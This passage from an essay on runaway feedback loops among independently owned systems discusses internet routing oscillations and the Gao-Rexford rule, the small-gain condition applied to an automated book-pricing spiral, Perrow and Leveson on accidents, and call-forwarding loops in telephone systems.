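Internet routing also provides an exact example of rules that are safe alone but unsafe together. *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) defines an outcome as stable if every network already uses the best route its neighbours' current choices allow. It gives an example with four networks and no stable outcome. *Implications of Autonomy for the Expressiveness of Policy Routing* (Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan, 2005) describes a simpler example with three networks.

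Networks 1, 2 and 3 each have a direct link to the same destination. Each can also send its traffic through one neighbour: 1 through 3, 3 through 2, and 2 through 1. Every operator prefers the route through the neighbour, but that route is available only while the neighbour is using its own direct link.

Suppose network 1 goes direct. Network 2 then goes through 1, so network 3 has only its direct route. Once 3 takes it, 1 prefers to go through 3. Suppose instead that network 1 already goes through 3. Network 2 must then go direct, so 3 goes through 2, and 1 loses its route. Either way, at least one network has a reason to change its route.

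The table follows the changes one at a time:

| Change | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Direct | Through 1 | Direct |
| 1 finds a better route | Through 3 | Through 1, no longer valid | Direct |
| 2 falls back | Through 3 | Direct | Direct |
| 3 finds a better route | Through 3, no longer valid | Direct | Through 2 |
| 1 falls back | Direct | Direct | Through 2 |
| 2 finds a better route | Direct | Through 1 | Through 2, no longer valid |
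| 3 falls back | Direct | Through 1 | Direct |

After six changes the networks are back where they started and repeat the cycle. The oscillation is endless but doesn't grow, since every cycle takes the same six changes. It still counts as a runaway loop because no operator wants it. According to Feamster and colleagues, such conflicts produce endless streams of routing updates unrelated to any real change in the network. The updates harm performance and make other faults harder to diagnose.

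The oscillation depends on all three operators' preferences. If network 3 preferred its direct route, network 1 would go through 3, network 2 would go direct, and the routes would stop changing. Either of the other two operators could end the oscillation in the same way, but any operator that did so would have to give up the route it likes best.

Timing can keep routes from settling even when a stable outcome exists. When just two networks each prefer to go through the other, the routes settle once one goes direct and the other goes through it. But if both start on their direct routes and switch at the same moment, both lose the route they just chose and switch back together, and this can repeat indefinitely.

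### Restrictions that each network can follow alone

Gao and Rexford found a rule that prevents these oscillations without requiring operators to reveal their policies. It builds on the contracts between networks. A customer pays a provider for access to the rest of the internet, while peers exchange their customers' traffic for free. A network customarily offers its customers every route it uses, but offers its providers and peers only the routes to itself and its customers.

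The rule requires a network to prefer any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider. Operators may rank the routes within each group as they like. Gao and Rexford prove that if every network follows the rule, the routes always settle, regardless of the starting point or the order of the updates. The guarantee still holds if any link or network is lost.

The proof assumes a hierarchy in which no network is a direct or indirect provider of its own provider. Routes through customers settle first, from the bottom of the hierarchy up, because each depends only on networks further down. Networks without such a route settle next, from the top down. They depend only on providers above them and on peers' customer routes that have already settled, so no network's choice ever depends on itself.

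The three-network example breaks these conditions. Suppose the destination is a customer of all three networks. Under the rule, network 1 could prefer the route through 3 only if 3 were also its customer. Likewise, 2 would have to be a customer of 3, and 1 a customer of 2. Each network would then be an indirect provider of its own provider, which the hierarchy excludes.

This result weakens the argument for inevitability, because owners can follow the rule without acting against their own interests. A network pays its providers to carry traffic but does not pay its customers, so operators already have a financial reason to follow it. Gao and Rexford thought this might explain why such oscillation had not yet occurred on the internet. Griffin and colleagues more cautiously wrote that nobody knew whether conflicting policies had caused any of the instability engineers had observed.

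Each network can follow the rule on its own but can't check the hierarchy from its own contracts. Gao and Rexford therefore propose a simpler registry that records only who provides service to whom. In the spring of 2001, the internet had at least 11,500 networks and 30,000 connections between them, and a computer could quickly search a map of that size for circles. The networks in a circle could then coordinate, or choose the shortest route instead.

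### The freedom that stability costs

Feamster and colleagues examined how freely operators could rank routes while remaining independent and keeping the right to hide routes from particular neighbours. They imagined a test that accepts or rejects a network's ranking based on that ranking alone. The test must treat all networks alike and still work as new ones join.

They proved that such a test can guarantee stability only if it is very strict. If an operator may prefer a route over one that is at least two links shorter, some combination of accepted rankings and hidden routes will oscillate. If an operator may prefer a route over one that is a single link shorter, accepted rankings can form a circle of conflicting preferences, which may or may not oscillate. To guarantee stability, the test would in effect have to make every operator choose the shortest route, even when a longer one was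 cheaper or ran through a paying customer.

A looser test that fits common practice would require operators to rank routes only by the neighbour they go through. If no operator hides routes, such rankings always have a stable outcome, though the networks may never reach it. If operators do hide routes, there may be no stable outcome.

Operators would have a little more freedom if each set a weight for its own links and all of them chose the route with the lowest total weight. Their choices would also be guaranteed to settle, but only if every operator counted all the links on a route equally. Suppose that direct links weigh 1, links between neighbours weigh 0.4, and each operator counts everything beyond its own first link at half weight. A route through one neighbour then weighs 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so operators prefer it to the direct route. They prefer the direct route to one through two neighbours,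 which weighs 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1. These preferences reproduce the three-network oscillation. If operators count every link at full weight, the route through one neighbour weighs 1.4, so all three networks choose the direct route and keep it.

Gao and Rexford could allow more freedom because they assumed a hierarchy and restricted which routes networks offer one another. Business arrangements don't always fit those restrictions. In 2001 a network called PSINet ended its peering agreement with another, AboveNet, which lost its connection to PSINet's customers. AboveNet restored the connection by paying a third network, Verio, to carry traffic to PSINet and nowhere else. Under Gao and Rexford's rule, Verio would have had to treat AboveNet as a full customer and prefer its routes to other destinations, even over routes that might have suited Verio better. Shao and Gao, in *Policy-rich interdomain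 routing with local coordination*, add that the internet has since become a dense mesh with many more possible paths, which the guidelines leave unused. They propose that networks coordinate locally.

Feamster and colleagues prove what is needed to guarantee that networks settle, not that networks with freer preferences usually oscillate. In one example from the paper, three networks prefer long routes to direct ones and always settle, but confirming this requires looking at all three rankings together. Separate owners who want certainty must therefore accept a common restriction, which has to be tighter the less they know about one another.

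### The small-gain condition

A similar trade-off applies to prices and other quantities. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a change in its input. If the product of the gains around a loop is below one, the loop is stable. Some loops settle without meeting this condition, known as the small-gain condition.

Separate owners could use the condition as a common rule. If each keeps its own system's gain below one, every loop the systems form will be stable, and no owner needs to know another's formula. But one owner can't guarantee stability alone. A system with a gain of 0.5 is safe with a counterparty whose gain is 1.5 but not with one whose gain is 3. Only a system with a gain of zero, which doesn't respond to other systems at all, is safe with every counterparty.

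Profnath priced its copy at 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, so to meet the condition, bordeebook would have had to keep its multiplier below 1 ÷ 0.9983, or about 1.0017. That is a markup of 0.17 per cent, or 17 cents on a $100 book, whereas bordeebook's actual rule added $27. A 17-cent markup would not have covered postage if bordeebook had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order.

Even with a permitted markup, both prices would have fallen slowly towards zero, because the gain would have been below one and the rules only multiplied.

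Bordeebook could have avoided both problems by basing its price on something outside the loop. Suppose another supplier would sell it a copy for $100, and bordeebook applied its usual multiplier to that cost. Its price would be $127.06, and profnath's would settle at $126.84. Bordeebook would earn its $27 margin but no longer respond to profnath's price. To respond partially, it could apply the multiplier to the average of profnath's price and the $100 cost. The loop gain would then be 0.63, and bordeebook's price would settle at about $174.

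If the reseller had no other supplier, an outside reference would still stop the spiral. The reseller would not regain its margin, though, because its business depended on a price gap that profnath's rule was bound to close.

### Combinations that nobody has tested

The fourth premise, that no owner can test every combination, is true for any large collection of systems. A combination that passes a test today may also fail later. Griffin and colleagues describe a group of networks with exactly one stable outcome, which disappears when a single link fails. An operator who tested the group with every link working would have found nothing wrong.

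However, owners don't need to test every combination if a proof covers them all. Gao and Rexford's proof applies to every ranking that follows their rule. The small-gain condition also covers every pricing formula within the limit. The CISPA researchers narrowed more than 900 billion pairs of servers to a manageable sample by studying how each server behaved alone.

The last step of the argument, from untested combinations to actual runaway loops, depends on how many combinations there are and how likely each is to run away. Suppose owners connect a million new pairs of systems, and each pair independently has a one in 100,000 chance of running away. The expected number of runaway loops is then ten, and the chance of having none is about one in 22,000. If a common rule makes runaway combinations ten times rarer, the expected number is still one. Only a rule that excludes such combinations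 altogether brings it to zero.

A rule of that kind works only if owners follow it. In one of Gao and Rexford's examples, a network that prefers a provider's route to a customer's can keep three networks switching routes indefinitely. So the argument holds where owners accept no common restriction or enough of them ignore the one they have, but not where they all follow a suitable one.

### Perrow and Leveson on inevitable accidents

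After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued more broadly that small failures sometimes combine into unavoidable, or "normal", accidents in technologies that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that people cannot foresee how the parts will affect each other, and tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone can understand and stop it. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". Perrow also argued that backup equipment can make matters worse by adding complexity.

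If Perrow is right, a common owner would not be enough to prevent accidents in these technologies. The AWS outage is at least consistent with his view, since three independent copies of a program, installed as a safeguard, interfered with each other. But a runaway loop can occur without complexity or tight coupling. The booksellers' loop consisted of two multiplications a day, and either seller had hours between rounds to intervene.

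Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling increase risk but reject the conclusion that accidents are inevitable in particular industries. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and commercial aircraft have very few accidents. He rated mining as much more loosely coupled, although it has historically been very dangerous. Perrow acknowledged that he might have judged an industry's coupling partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

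Their main objection is that complexity and coupling depend on a system's design, which engineers can usually choose. Two nuclear plants can differ greatly in both. Backup equipment is also among the least effective ways to make a system safe. It is usually better and cheaper to remove the hazard, for example by using a less dangerous material.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because of how components interact. In a passage in *System safety* (2018), she describes safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem". On this view, besides making each part more dependable, designers must decide what the whole system must never do, then enforce limits on its behaviour.

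This describes the booksellers' case well. Both programs were perfectly reliable, but nobody enforced a limit on what they did together. Enforcing a limit usually requires someone with authority over the whole system, and separate owners have no such person. Gao and Rexford's rule is one way to do without that person, because every operator builds the limit into its own rankings. Leveson's argument about what engineers can achieve is stronger than Perrow's, but his pessimism remains reasonable where nobody can set limits for the whole system and the owners have not agreed on any.

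### Call forwarding as a test

Telephone engineers have dealt with a version of this problem since computers began to control telephone switches in the 1960s. They call each addition to the basic service, such as voicemail or call forwarding, a feature. A feature interaction occurs when one feature changes how another works. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, stresses that many interactions are useful, but lists many harmful ones.

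One of them is a forwarding loop. Alice, an office worker, signs up for a mobility service. Her office phone forwards every call to the service, which looks up her location and forwards the call there. This works until Alice is in her office. The service then forwards the call to her office phone, which sends it back to the service, even though each feature is doing what Alice wanted.

In another example, a feature waits until two phones are free and then connects them. Alice and Bob both use it to reach each other while Alice is on another call. When both phones are free, the two copies of the feature start calling at about the same time and block each other. Both fail, wait and try again together, so they keep failing even though both phones are free between attempts. If each copy waited a random time before retrying, the deadlock would probably end after a few tries.

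Zave notes that features may come from different people at different times, and that subscribers expect to use them in any combination. Five features that a subscriber can switch on or off allow 32 combinations for one phone, and calls to people with their own features add more.

Call forwarding is a good test of the argument because many people choose their own rules without knowing everyone else's. In Cisco Community's *Call Forward conflict*, a user describes a help desk of about ten people who forward their phones when they leave their desks. Some unknowingly forward to each other, and callers then hear a fast busy signal.

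Suppose three of the ten are away, and each has forwarded calls to a colleague chosen at random. The chance of a loop is about 4 per cent. If three people forward their calls this way every working day, the help desk can expect about ten loops a year. If all ten people forward their calls, a loop is certain, because no phone is left to ring.

The consequences depend on the phone system. Cisco's software limits how many times it will forward a call (12 by default, according to Cisco Support Community's *Forwarded calls problem*) and drops the call when it reaches the limit. The caller reaches nobody, but other calls continue as normal.

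Systems without an effective limit have done worse. Meic (2005), in *Call Forward Loop*, reported that forwarding two phones to each other "usually killed" Asterisk, an open-source phone system. An operator complained on a forum run by Thirdlane, which makes phone software, that one customer's forwarding loop could crash a shared system for every customer. Limiting the number of calls per extension had not helped because the loop ran inside the server. Someone replied in 2017 that one forwarding method used a component that could not detect such loops, and that users kept defeating other checks by adding another layer of forwarding.

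These short forum posts show that similar mistakes by users can end in a busy signal on one system and a crash on another, but they can't show how common either outcome is.

In each of these cases, one organisation ran the phone system and could set a limit for everyone. This is harder on the internet, as Lennox and Schulzrinne explain in *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony*. Engineers had usually resolved interactions by describing all the features together and correcting them at the design stage. That no longer works when the features belong to companies that don't know of each other, or that compete and have no interest in cooperating. Lennox and Schulzrinne suggest that independent services could place test calls to a customer's phone under different conditions. These tests would check real combinations in use but miss any that the testers had not thought to try.

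### Why a loop need not do serious harm

The argument for inevitability shows at most that loops will form. People often conclude that loops must also do serious harm, which requires two more premises, that nothing stops the loop in time and that it affects something important. Leveson and colleagues make a similar point about Perrow's theory, which they say covers the likelihood of an accident but not its consequences. A teddy bear factory, for example, can have complicated processes but cannot release a cloud of toxic gas.

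Even an endless loop may do little harm. In the three networks' sequence of six changes, every packet still reaches its destination. When network 1 switches to the route through 3, for instance, network 2 briefly keeps sending its traffic to 1, and 1 passes it to 3, which delivers it. Packets would circle only if all three networks were sending traffic through their neighbours at once, which could happen if they all switched together. *Routing regardless of Network Stability* (Laekhanukit, Vetta and Wilfong, 2013) therefore treats the delivery of packets as a separate question from whether the routes settle.

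Owners also need less cooperation to limit harm than to prevent loops. They can guarantee that no loop will form only if everyone follows a restriction, whereas one bookseller could have stopped the price spiral alone by setting a price ceiling. That ceiling would not have harmed anyone else, but other protective limits can, as when Spanish power plants disconnected themselves and raised the voltage for the plants that remained.

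Some of the people at risk from a loop have no way to limit it. The other customers on the shared phone system had not forwarded their calls, and no setting on their own phones could have kept the server running.
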